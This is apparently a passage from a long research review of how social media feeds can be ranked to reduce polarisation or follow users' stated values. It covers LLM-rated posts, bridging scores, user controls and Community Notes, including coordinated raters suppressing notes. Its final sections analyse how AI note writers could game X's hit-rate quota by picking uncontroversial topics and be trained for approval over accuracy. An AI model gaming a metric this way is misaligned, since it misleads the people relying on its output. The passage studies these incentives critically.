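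Pooling the arms tests whether well-informed researchers can reduce polarisation by changing feeds, and all five estimates are in that direction. Pooling is less useful for choosing a ranker. Each arm had between 1,312 and 1,444 participants, too few to separate effects this small, and Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two Jigsaw rankers.

### When a language model guesses what both sides would like

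Diverse Approval is the ranker closest to the idea behind Community Notes, but it had to replace the most important part, ratings from people, with a language model's estimates. It used a classifier to find posts about political or social issues in the participant's feed and swapped them for posts from a regularly refreshed stock, drawn from low-slant news outlets, civil society groups, governors, members of Congress and other sources. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had rated each post in the stock from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find it, and again for an average Democrat.

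A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3, and its score was the lower of the two. A post rated 3 and 4 qualified with a score of 3, while one rated 5 and 2 did not qualify. Enthusiasm on one side therefore couldn't make up for dislike on the other. This is stricter than the Community Notes approach, which averages the ratings and limits the gap between them.

Diverse Approval reduced polarisation by only 0.011 SD, well within what chance could produce. The margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the best arm's, so the result doesn't show that the method fails. The ranker also reduced time on X by about half a minute a day, or roughly 17%, and likes, shares and similar actions there by about a quarter. Replacing political posts can't be the whole reason, since Challenging Stereotypes also replaced them and time on X went up. A lack of personal relevance may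 have contributed, because Diverse Approval drew on the same pool of posts for everyone, while Challenging Stereotypes chose some posts to fit each participant's views.

Stray and colleagues say that the model's ratings were "not systematically validated". They did check the classifier that picked out political posts, and it agreed with human labels 89% of the time. Without a similar check on the ratings, nobody knows whether real Republicans would have valued the posts that the model predicted they would. A model's ratings for an "average Republican" may reflect a stereotype, and they can't account for a post that annoyed one side for a reason that emerged yesterday. Votes on notes record such reactions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a feed that ranks on real approval from both sides.

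### Showing people less hostility

Demoting hostile posts doesn't require knowing what the other side approves of. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this kind of demotion on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint of a study published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before the researchers changed the ranking.

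The study consisted of two parallel experiments with 1,256 people in total, all Democrats or Republicans. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, the treatment group in one experiment had flagged posts moved far down their feeds, and the treatment group in the other had extra flagged posts inserted. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
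|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The near-symmetry makes the finding more convincing, because a spurious result would be unlikely to reverse when the researchers reversed the treatment. By the day after the experiment, the changes in emotion had disappeared but the effects on warmth remained. Piccardi and colleagues didn't follow participants beyond that day, and they recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

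Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with Piccardi's 2.1 and suggest that the research may be producing replicable results. But Piccardi's figure measures extra warmth towards the other party, while Stray's measures how much the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed, which is partly due to cooler feelings towards their own side.

In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on engagement. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they viewed, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Falls of 38% and 16% would matter a lot to a platform if they were real, but the sample was too small to tell. The null result is therefore only weak evidence that a platform can demote such posts without losing engagement.

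The Bluesky experiment that Northwestern University described went further, because Bluesky's open design let William Brady and colleagues build the entire feed for 2,000 users. They compared feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Before the vote, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and after the vote it contained nearly 80% more. After the election, people whose feed limited toxic posts and very frequent posters enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

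This is the opposite of the fall in reported experience under Stray's rankers, but the comparisons differ. Brady's team compared its feed with its own engagement formula, while Stray's compared five rankers with the existing ones on Facebook, Reddit and X, which included years of work on quality. Bluesky's users also lean left. Together, the experiments suggest that people don't much miss the most hostile posts, and that adding unfamiliar political material is more likely to annoy them.

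### How bridging buries contested subjects

Ranking for agreement favours subjects on which people already agree. *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) used data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook to work out what a simple bridging rule would favour. The links at the top came from higher-quality websites, but the rule could also push down links about controversial topics. "Censors" is a strong word for moving links down a feed, though moving them far enough down has much the same effect as removing them.

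Suppose a feed has three places for six candidate posts and scores each post by its approval rate on the side that likes it less, as Diverse Approval did with its ratings.

| Post | Approval, left | Approval, right | Bridging score | Score minus topic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden: pruning roses | 80% | 76% | 76 | +9 |
| Garden: tomato blight | 70% | 66% | 66 | −1 |
| Garden: a neighbour's shed | 60% | 58% | 58 | −9 |
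| Guns: an owner explains why he backs background checks | 55% | 45% | 45 | +22 |
| Guns: "Ban them all" | 85% | 15% | 15 | −8 |
| Guns: "Come and take them" | 10% | 80% | 10 | −13 |

The three gardening posts fill the feed when it is ranked by bridging score. The gun owner's post ranks below them, even though it is the one that might help people understand each other. The rule works well for comparing posts on the same subject but badly for comparing posts on different subjects, because a post's score depends on both its subject and how it treats that subject.

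Community Notes has a milder form of the problem. X publishes notes about immigration far less often than notes about scams, but a post about immigration stays in the feed whether or not a note appears under it. In a feed ranked for bridging, the post itself would be ranked lower. This would most affect groups whose concerns are controversial because other people object to them.

Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to account for topics if a platform wants to keep them all represented. One way, shown in the last column of the table, is to subtract the average score for posts on the same topic. The gun owner's post then comes first, followed by the roses and the tomatoes, and the two slogans stay out. Another way is to give each topic a share of the feed and rank for bridging only within each topic.

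Either version requires the platform to define the topics, which bridging can't do, and the definitions affect the ranking. If "guns" were part of a broad "politics" category that included popular posts about potholes, the gun owner's post might rank low again. If "background checks" were a topic of its own, his post would compete only with other posts about them. The labels can also be partisan, since one side may file a story under voter fraud and the other under access to voting.

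The platform must also decide how much of the feed each topic gets. If it copies the shares that engagement ranking produced, outrage will still determine the mix of topics, and bridging will affect only which posts appear on each one. If it gives every topic an equal share, a person with no interest in guns will see a lot about them. It could instead ask users which topics they want and use bridging to choose the posts within each.

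### Whose reasons does a depolarising feed serve?

Suppose Nadia is campaigning against a deportation policy that has separated families on her street. She follows other campaigners, and learns from their often angry posts when hearings are and which officials are responsible. A ranker that demotes moral outrage would put many of these posts below ones that interest her less. She hasn't asked to feel warmer towards people who voted for the policy, and she may have thought carefully about why she doesn't.

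A survey-trained feed could in principle learn this about Nadia, but a bridging score can't reflect it because the score is the same for every reader. If her reasons changed and nobody else's did, every post's bridging score would stay the same. The score depends on what groups have in common, so an individual's reasons matter only as far as other people share them.

Stray and colleagues say they want to make destructive conflict constructive, without eliminating conflict. But the warmth scale can't distinguish the two kinds. It would count Nadia's considered coldness as polarisation, along with the coldness of someone who wrongly believes that most of his opponents approve of violence. An objective that tracked people's reasons would correct his mistake and leave her judgment alone. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants' feelings changed without any measurable improvement in their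 news knowledge or any change in how much violence they thought the other side would support. The Bluesky experiment came closer to measuring reasons, because it tested how accurately people judged other users' views. People with the redesigned feed judged how inappropriate others found toxic posts more accurately than people with the engagement feed, who misjudged it.

Klenk's account raises a related worry about method. A feed could make Nadia warmer towards her opponents by showing her a thoughtful argument from one of them, or by hiding their insults so that she has less to be angry about. The argument gives her a reason to change her mind. Hiding the insults removes a provocation and, if the insults were typical of her opponents, also removes a reason for her to dislike them. Challenging Stereotypes aims openly at misperceptions, because earlier research found that partisans think their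 opponents are more extreme than they are. But it selects unusual cases, and regularly seeing liberals who doubt immigration could give people a new false impression of what most liberals think.

The usual defence is that engagement ranking imposes a goal too. A feed that raises outrage by 37% changes how people see their opponents, which none of them asked for. If a platform will influence political feeling anyway, it might as well do so for a purpose it can defend in public. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the present feed as natural, but it doesn't show that a depolarising feed serves its users' reasons, only that the present feed doesn't either. Some users would also find it more intrusive for a platform to change their feelings deliberately than as a side effect of selling advertisements, even if they preferred the results.

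A better argument is that hostility harms people other than the one who feels it. We don't let a factory decide how much smoke to release, and a feed that made millions of people slightly more hostile could damage elections and public debate in ways that no single user has reason to prevent alone. Nadia might accept this argument as a citizen and want everyone's feed to be calmer, while still wanting to keep her own unchanged. On this view, depolarisation is a legitimate goal with a downside for some users, and the platform should be open about both. The comparison with smoke is weakest on who sets the limit. Voters can change the laws that regulate factories, but a platform's owner would decide which kinds of anger count as harmful.

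Letting people switch the ranking off would protect Nadia, although the most hostile users might be the first to do so. To offer that choice, a platform would have to tell people what the ranking is for. On the recruitment screen for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the researchers said they were "trying to make a better user experience" and would make small changes to what people saw. Experimenters often have to keep a hypothesis vague, but platforms don't. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so their continued use can't count as consent. Researchers could end the next experiment by telling participants how the ranker was meant to affect their feelings and asking whether they wanted to keep it.

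## Can a feed follow values that users or researchers state explicitly?

The researchers who tested depolarising rankers chose the goal themselves, but Nadia, the campaigner against a deportation policy, might prefer to choose her own. Either way, each post has to be scored against the chosen value. Since 2023 researchers have done this by giving a large language model a written definition of the value and having it rate how strongly each post fits. Feeds ranked this way left partisans less hostile than an engagement feed did when researchers picked the value. Users who picked their own values could usually tell the resulting feed from X's own. These experiments each lasted a single session, so they don't show whether people would keep such a feed.

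### From a value to a number

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The team included staff from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. The paper describes how a large company might build one value, political diversity, into a news recommender.

"Diversity" is too vague to rank on, so the company first chooses a narrower idea, such as constructive disagreement. It writes a question for human raters about whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. As with surveys, it then adds a model's predictions of the raters' answers to the ranking formula. After a test on a small group of users, staff negotiate over any fall in engagement. If the change launches, they limit how far later changes may reduce the diversity score, and they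 keep checking that the score still measures what they intended.

The plan to diversify the feed assumes that the feed lacks diversity and that more diversity would make readers more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call the evidence on both assumptions mixed. They also say that most metrics are proxies. For instance, time spent on an article overstates older readers' satisfaction if they read more slowly. They add that a metric needs to be legitimate as well as accurate, since people may accept one measure and reject an equally accurate one because of who chose it and how.

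A company can measure a value using behaviour, surveys or human labels. Labels suit values that a single reader can't judge, but paid raters are expensive and can cover only a small share of posts. Language models offered a way to avoid that cost.

### Turning a questionnaire into a ranking rule

Social scientists already define attitudes precisely, because vague survey questions give unreliable answers. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) reused those definitions for ranking. They used a five-step method to turn an established social science measure into a ranking goal, which they call a societal objective function.

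1. Choose the measure. They took "anti-democratic attitudes", which political scientists had divided into eight variables, including dislike of opposing partisans, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation.
2. Write a rule for rating posts on each variable from 1 to 3. For dislike of opponents, raters looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got 1, a post with one got 2, and a post with both got 3.
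3. Add the eight ratings, which gives each post a total between 8 and 24.
4. Turn the same rules into instructions for GPT-4, so that it can rate any number of posts.
5. Sort the feed so that the posts with the highest totals come last.

The second step replaces a measure of people's attitudes with a prediction of how a post will affect its readers. Survey respondents say whether, for example, their party should refuse to accept an election it loses. The researchers instead rated how far a post would promote such an attitude in its readers, based on features of its text. Two of them rated 405 political Facebook posts and agreed closely, which shows that the rules were clear but not that the predictions were right.

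### What the first experiments found

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues tested the method with their own ratings before using GPT-4. They randomly divided 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans into seven groups. Six groups each scrolled through 60 political posts on a mock site called PolitiFeed, and the seventh saw no feed. Participants then rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the researchers reversed the scale to measure animosity. The table compares the other groups with the one whose feed ranked posts by likes, shares and comments.

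| What participants saw | Difference in animosity (points) |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced with others | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 |
| Chronological order | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

The value-ranked feed did no better than the chronological one, and people who saw no feed were the least hostile. These results are stronger evidence that ranking political posts by engagement does harm than that ranking them by democratic values does good. The differences for the first two feeds are also uncertain, because the reported p-values (0.02 and 0.04) do not appear to be corrected for the 21 possible comparisons between seven groups, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction.

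The June 2023 replication, with 558 new participants, is more convincing. Average animosity was 74.8 after the engagement feed, 69.0 after a feed ranked on the researchers' ratings and 69.3 after one ranked on GPT-4's. Both differences from the engagement feed remained statistically significant after correction. GPT-4 could therefore replace the human raters. This experiment had no chronological feed for comparison.

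Participants spent about as long on the reranked feeds as on the engagement feed, and were no less satisfied. Support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, did not change in the first experiment, and the second was not designed to test it. Jia and colleagues note that earlier research had also found this attitude harder to shift than dislike.

The blurred posts made people much more likely to agree that the site threatened free expression or tried to manipulate its users, but moving the same posts down the feed did not. Participants could see the warnings but could not tell that the posts had been reordered, so their lack of complaint is weak evidence that they would have approved of the reordering.

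Jia and colleagues expected a smaller effect in ordinary feeds because every post on PolitiFeed was political. They cite estimates that only about 2% of posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter were political. When Piccardi and colleagues later used the same eight attitudes to rerank people's real feeds on X, warmth towards the other party rose by about two points.

### Letting users set the weights

Jia and colleagues picked one value for everyone. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that lets each user weigh 19. The list comes from Schwartz, who arranged basic values in a circle so that neighbours, such as caring and equality, go together and opposites, such as caring and achievement, pull against each other. GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show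 me less) and 1 (show me more), and

score = w₁ · v₁ + w₂ · v₂ + … + w₁₉ · v₁₉

where each w is the user's weight for a value and each v is the model's rating of the post on it. Suppose Nadia gives equality a weight of 1, caring 0.5 and pleasure −0.5, and leaves the rest at zero. The ratings here are invented.

| Post | Equality | Caring | Pleasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner explains how to support a family at a hearing | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
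| A stranger says such families deserve no help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A friend posts a beach video | 0 | 1 | 6 | −2.5 |

The first result is what Nadia wanted, and she got it without clicking on anything. The other two show a problem with the scale. A rating of 0 covers both posts unrelated to a value and posts that contradict it, so an attack on equality gets the same equality rating as a recipe. Nadia can't demote the attack by raising her weight on equality. She could lower the weight on another value that the post expresses, such as the safety of society, but that would also demote posts about flood defences.

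Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed reranked by one of their values. In March 2025, 141 American X users completed a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers then reranked about 270 posts from each person's feed by one of that person's top values. They showed the first 20 beside the first 20 in X's order, without labels, and asked which feed contained more of the value. Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If participants guessed whenever they could not see the difference, they saw it in about half the trials.

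People recognised feeds ranked for caring 90% of the time, but those ranked for independent action only 62% of the time and those ranked for respect, meaning not upsetting others, 47%. X's feed already contained a lot of pleasure and novelty, so ranking for similar values may have changed it less.

In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. People who changed one slider could later recognise their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. If people who saw no difference guessed correctly half the time, those who changed several sliders saw a difference in only about a quarter of trials. Within this group, recognition did not fall significantly as the number of changed sliders rose.

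Participants who could move all 19 sliders mostly chose weights that fitted their survey answers, but the average correlation was only moderate (0.39). This is probably because people don't always want to read about what they value in life. Someone can care deeply about personal safety and not want a feed full of posts about burglaries. Ranking on a values questionnaire alone would miss this, so the sliders are better evidence of why a person would want to look at a post.

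The value-based order had almost no relation to X's (a rank correlation of 0.06). However, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested only whether people recognised the feed ranked by their values, not whether they liked it better.

### What a longer menu changes

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) let X users choose from 78 values. Its browser extension collects about 70 posts from a user's feed, has a language model rate how strongly each expresses the chosen values (not at all, weakly or strongly), and reorders them within five to ten seconds. In interviews, 10 of 12 users preferred the full set of values to a shorter list from a single theory. One user found that their first choices had filled the feed with politics, worked out which values might be responsible, and changed them.

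The satisfaction of a dozen interviewees is weak evidence that the controls work, partly because people like having controls regardless. Stray and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment in which users were more satisfied with a system that gave them controls, even though the controls had random effects. Users may also fail to notice when controls have large effects. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoided the first problem by running blind comparisons.

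Kolluri and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 257 people had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. Some could use the whole library, and others could use only one of the six lists it came from. Participants reranked their feeds about seven times on average, and generally wanted more cheerfulness, usefulness and wisdom, and less spam.

The list of values people could choose from affected what they appeared to value. People with a short list gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group found more precise substitutes, such as "Tolerance" or "Care, compassion, empathy". If so, some of the weight on "Equality" in the short list reflected support for values that weren't on it. Those whose short list included "Adherence to norms" ignored it, but those with the full library demoted it.

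The extension suggests five values to new users with the full library, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may also influence what people explore. Of these users, 88.6% went on to use the suggested value "Knowledge, Informativeness", though informative posts might have been popular anyway.

The designers narrowed the list of values in two steps before participants saw it. They started with 145 values and kept 111 that a reader could identify in a single post. They then merged values that often appeared together in a sample of posts from X, keeping whichever came first in their procedure. This could combine values with different meanings because X's users tend to express them together. Participants who were given short lists named values that were missing, and the full library included about two-thirds of these. One participant wanted "great wealth accumulation" and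 others wanted posts about queer identity, but the library included neither.

Because a value had to show up in a single post, Kolluri and colleagues dropped "Diversity of Content", which describes a whole feed. The same rule means no slider could represent what Ruth minds about her road-rage clips. She objects to watching 120 of them when she should be asleep, and no single clip expresses that. She could demote novelty, but that would also hide good posts and still leave her scrolling at one in the morning.

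### Asking in ordinary words

A written instruction can be more specific than a slider and can include a reason. Ruth could write, "Stop showing me road-rage clips, because I always regret them in the morning." The driving instructor with the same viewing record could write, "Keep the road-rage clips, because I use them in lessons." Their feeds would then differ, as the sensitivity test requires.

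People asked to describe the feed they want often don't know what to write. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). For example, someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm is too much. The researchers built a chatbot that interviews users about what a feed is for, which topics belong in it, and which qualities make a post good or bad. After each answer, the user rates the preference as mild, ordinary or essential.

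One participant had asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. After the interview, the description of their preferences specified a focus on the United States, a calm tone, brief background and a link to a reputable source, with a penalty for posts that urged readers to call their representatives. A language model used the description to filter out irrelevant posts and then score the rest.

Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 Americans, who each wrote a description of a feed. Half then went through the interview, while the other half wrote a second description after reading a list of things to consider, such as how they wanted to feel and what they wanted to avoid. Each person rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, drawn from a fixed set of 20,000 Bluesky posts, and said which feed they preferred.

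Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their own first description, and 23% were neutral. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly. Both groups had a second attempt, so practice alone can't explain the gain. People whose first descriptions had left out their particular tastes benefited most.

Both feeds in each comparison were built from what the user said, so the study doesn't show that people prefer such feeds to engagement ranking. The interviewer may also have created some of the preferences it recorded. It offered examples with its questions, such as whether snark should be "light/playful only" or sharper, and a participant with no settled view might have just picked one. Researchers could check this by interviewing the same people twice with different examples. If the two descriptions differed a lot, the examples probably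 shaped much of what people said.

Users can at least correct preferences that they have written down. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of each user's instructions, with buttons to strengthen or weaken each one and an option to rewrite it. Users could then choose to see fewer of the posts that they watch out of habit. In *PILOT* (2025), a set of controls for building feeds, users can pause, edit or remove each recorded preference, or return to an earlier version. They can type requests in plain language. A language model helps to express these requests, suggests related terms and tags posts by topic, but it never scores or reranks posts.

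That design gives up some flexibility to give users more control. A filter for a topic or an author can't express a preference like "calm but not dull", but a user who gets a bad result can find the filter that caused it. When a model scores posts against written instructions, the user can read the instructions and still not know why a post ranked first.

### How well does a model read a value?

On 200 posts that Jia and colleagues held out for testing, GPT-4's total scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' (a rank correlation of 0.75). Its ratings on individual variables were weaker. They matched the researchers' ratings 81.5% of the time on average, but the researchers gave the lowest rating 79.2% of the time, so always giving that rating would have matched them almost as often.

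GPT-4 did worst on support for undemocratic practices. The researchers gave 99% of the posts a 1, and GPT-4 agreed with them on only 72.5%. Its instructions may partly explain this. They call for a 2 when a post contains name-calling or emotional language, even if it doesn't support undemocratic practices, and for a 3 when it has all of these features. They give no rating for a post that calmly argues for ignoring a court ruling. A ranker that follows these rules could demote rude posts without demoting polite authoritarian ones.

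Later systems seem to do better. Kolluri and colleagues' model matched people's judgements of whether a value was present in a post 81.2% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked their model against 4,562 posts that people had labelled for the research behind *Whose Values?* (2025). On the scale from 0 to 6, its ratings differed from the typical human rating by 0.95 on average, while an individual person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

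The model predicts the average reader's rating about as well as a person does, but this is easier than it sounds, because anyone who avoids extreme ratings will tend to land near an average. The figures also show how much people disagree, and a personal feed needs to match the judgement of the person who set its weights. A post praising strict border controls might express safety to the average rater and cruelty to Nadia. A post's meaning can depend on who wrote it too, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' model is given the text, images and links but not the author. They also warn that language models may favour values common in Western countries, and that there is no objective set of labels to check against.

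### Who would use the controls?

Experimenters paid people to adjust sliders and answer interviewers' questions, but few users use ranking controls on real platforms, according to participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems. Kolluri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether people would eventually return to engagement ranking. If they did, it would support the platforms' claim that users prefer it.

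Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that the weights users set mostly increased posts about the welfare of others, and had less effect on posts about status and success. This is encouraging, but participants may have chosen "caring" partly to look good to the researchers. People who use the controls might also see less of what they disagree with. Because people's values are correlated with their political views, Kolluri and colleagues worry about value-based filter bubbles. One remedy that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest is to limit how far anyone can move a value from its usual level in the population. This would let the platform overrule some users' considered choices to protect everyone else's interests.

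Following a user's explicit request can sometimes put that user at risk. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder should refuse their request for dieting videos. If people's reasons depend only on what they endorse, refusing is hard to justify unless the illness is distorting the request. Refusing may be required if their reasons also depend on their real interests.

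The platform would also need a default for the majority who never open the settings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention that a system could learn value weights from past behaviour, but Ruth and the driving instructor would then get identical weights. A feed described as following their values would again show them the same clips.

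## What happens when people and AI systems optimise for the new signals?

When a score decides what millions of people see, some people have a reason to push it up or down, and they can do so without being dishonest. A party loyalist who rates every note on her candidate's posts "not helpful" may mean each rating sincerely, and a company that trains a note-writing model on past ratings is trying to write notes that people like. Most of the evidence concerns Community Notes, because X publishes its ratings and code. The platforms that rank on survey answers publish neither, so outsiders have little chance of catching anyone who games their rankings.

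### Raters who mark down good notes

Truong and colleagues ran simulations in which X's code missed over 40% of good notes even with honest raters, though their discussion gives a range of 30–40% in the mildest conditions. They also simulated bad raters, who rate poor notes as everyone else does but mark down notes that are good enough to publish.

Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, scoring broke down, and the only notes that appeared were ones that fell short of the standard. The collapse was sudden because of the filter that drops raters whose votes often disagree with the outcome. It caught most of the bad raters while they were rare. Above roughly 12%, there were enough of them to change the outcomes even without coordinating, so their votes agreed with the results and the filter stopped dropping them.

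Bad raters who targeted only notes leaning one way had to make up about 20% of all raters to keep every targeted note from being published, while notes leaning the other way appeared as usual. That figure assumes that honest raters aren't polarised and choose notes without regard to side. Under other assumptions, a smaller group could hide 90% of the targeted notes, and in one case 5% of raters was enough. Such suppression can be detected from the share of targeted notes that got published, which fell from about 20% to 1%, but only with a reliable way to tell which way a note leans. The algorithm's own estimates of slant can be inaccurate.

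These percentages are hard to apply to X. Twelve per cent of the 1.07 million raters in Andreou and Sirivianos's data would be almost 130,000 people, and nobody has found hostile raters on that scale. But the simulated bad raters spread their votes over all the notes, whereas real partisans can concentrate on the posts they care about.

Indicator found what may be the first documented case, from the 2024 UK general election. Five accounts, two of them active almost only during the campaign, marked down 97% of the corrective notes on tweets they wanted to protect. The tweets came from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others in the Conservative Party. The five also wrote notes saying the tweets needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Across 84 tweets, more notes than usual lost their public status.

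It's hard to say how much of that the five accounts caused. Notes on a prime minister's tweets during an election campaign attract many other partisan raters, so they would probably lose their status more often than most notes anyway. Indicator also reports that the group's objections weren't always wrong, that some of its efforts failed, and that nobody knows who ran it.

*Gaming Consensus*, a 2026 study by Stanford researchers and X staff, reports that a few coordinated ratings could also lift some weaker notes over the threshold, and that X has since added safeguards.

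### Giving some raters more weight

One proposed defence is the quality score for each rater that Goyal and colleagues suggest. It is a weight, w, that reflects how well the person's past ratings have tracked quality. Their model takes each rating and subtracts what the rater's leniency and viewpoint would predict, which leaves a remainder, d. If we leave out a small penalty term,

note score = sum of (w × d) / sum of w²

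The current formula in effect sets every w to 1, so the score is a plain average of the remainders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight raters leave a remainder of 0.5 on a note and two leave −0.5. The average is 0.30, below X's threshold of 0.40. If those two had a record of voting by party or at random, their weights might be 0.48, and the score would be 0.42.

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. Most weights were close to 1, and the lowest 1% were 0.48 or less. The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy, which would help with both the shortage of raters and manipulation. Accuracy here means agreement with the same model's estimate a few days later, so a model that quickly reached a stable but wrong estimate would also score well. On artificial data, where the researchers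 knew the true quality of every note, the new model's error was about a quarter lower when 30% of raters were bad.

A simulated attack added hostile ratings from groups of like-minded raters to the real data. Under the alternative formula, the scores of the targeted notes moved 8–39% less than under the present one. That measure squares the distances, so the reduction in typical distance was smaller, at 4–22%. The change would make a campaign like the one in the UK somewhat harder but would not prevent it.

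Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that any reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it, and that a large enough group could shift the quality estimates used to assess everyone. Truong's filter failed for the same reason. The weights could also penalise a specialist who spots a flaw that other raters miss. Goyal and colleagues reply that the specialist's weight will recover once later ratings agree with the specialist, but later ratings may never agree.

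### Notes written by machines

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes in the seven months to March. In May, a headline now listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* attributed half of X's notes to eight bots. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for X and built the Community Writer, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that this one system proposed 41% of all notes in June and produced 52% of those that appeared.

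People still decide which notes appear, through the same formula as before, but the Community Writer relies on predictions of their approval at almost every step.

1. A model predicts which posts will end up with a published note, and the system skips many of the others.
2. Two versions of X's Grok model research the post and draft notes. One of them has had extra training on what people found helpful in the past.
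3. Further models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. One of these checks mainly for evidence, by comparing screenshots of the cited source with the post.
4. After submission, another model looks at the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem to be failing, sometimes after only three ratings.

X also limits how many notes AI writers can write each day, based on their hit rate. This is the number of their notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number that received enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and one of 20% allows 500. By Miller and colleagues' figures, the average human writer would have a hit rate of about 1.4%.

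X's quota lets AI writers with higher hit rates submit more notes, so a writer can raise its allowance without writing any better by choosing subjects that people already agree about. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27% of notes about scams and 7% of notes about immigration. If raters also rejected 5% of the notes on each subject, a bot that wrote only about scams would have a hit rate of about 22% and could submit 500 notes a day, while a bot that wrote equally well about immigration would have a hit rate of 2% and a small allowance. X designed the quota to save volunteers' time, and it probably does, but it discourages AI writers from covering the subjects where notes are scarcest.

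### Does approval teach accuracy or agreeable wording?

Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer on approval, views, speed and the number of ratings it uses, but don't test whether outside experts would judge its notes true. It does well on the measures they use. It produces more than half of the published notes with only 22% of contributors' ratings, and when it and someone else both propose a note on a post, its note comes first 60% of the time.

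The R Street study found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Among notes that got enough ratings for a verdict, raters judged 88.8% of the AI notes helpful and 68.5% of the human ones. R Street treats the second comparison as a way to isolate quality. It does exclude notes that too few people rated, but it still measures raters' approval, and bots and people choose different posts to annotate.

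Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. Raters can tick reasons for their verdicts, and the table gives the average share of raters who ticked each reason on posts that had both kinds of note. The favourable reasons come from raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful, and the critical ones from raters who had reservations.

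| Reason ticked | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The AI notes did better on sources and tone. Critics called them incorrect about as often as human notes, and the small difference in the last row could easily be chance. The advantage in sources seems real, because the AI's sources also scored higher for factual reporting in independent ratings of news sites (3.48 against 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5). However, those ratings covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human ones. Raters often found the AI notes unnecessary because the AI had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

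Li and Bakker built their writer from general-purpose models and did not train it on ratings, so its calm tone and respectable sources are what a language model produces with instructions and a little screening. The Community Writer, by contrast, was trained for approval. To show what that training changes, experts would have to check notes from both kinds of system, including notes X never published, without knowing which system wrote each one. Nobody has published such an experiment.

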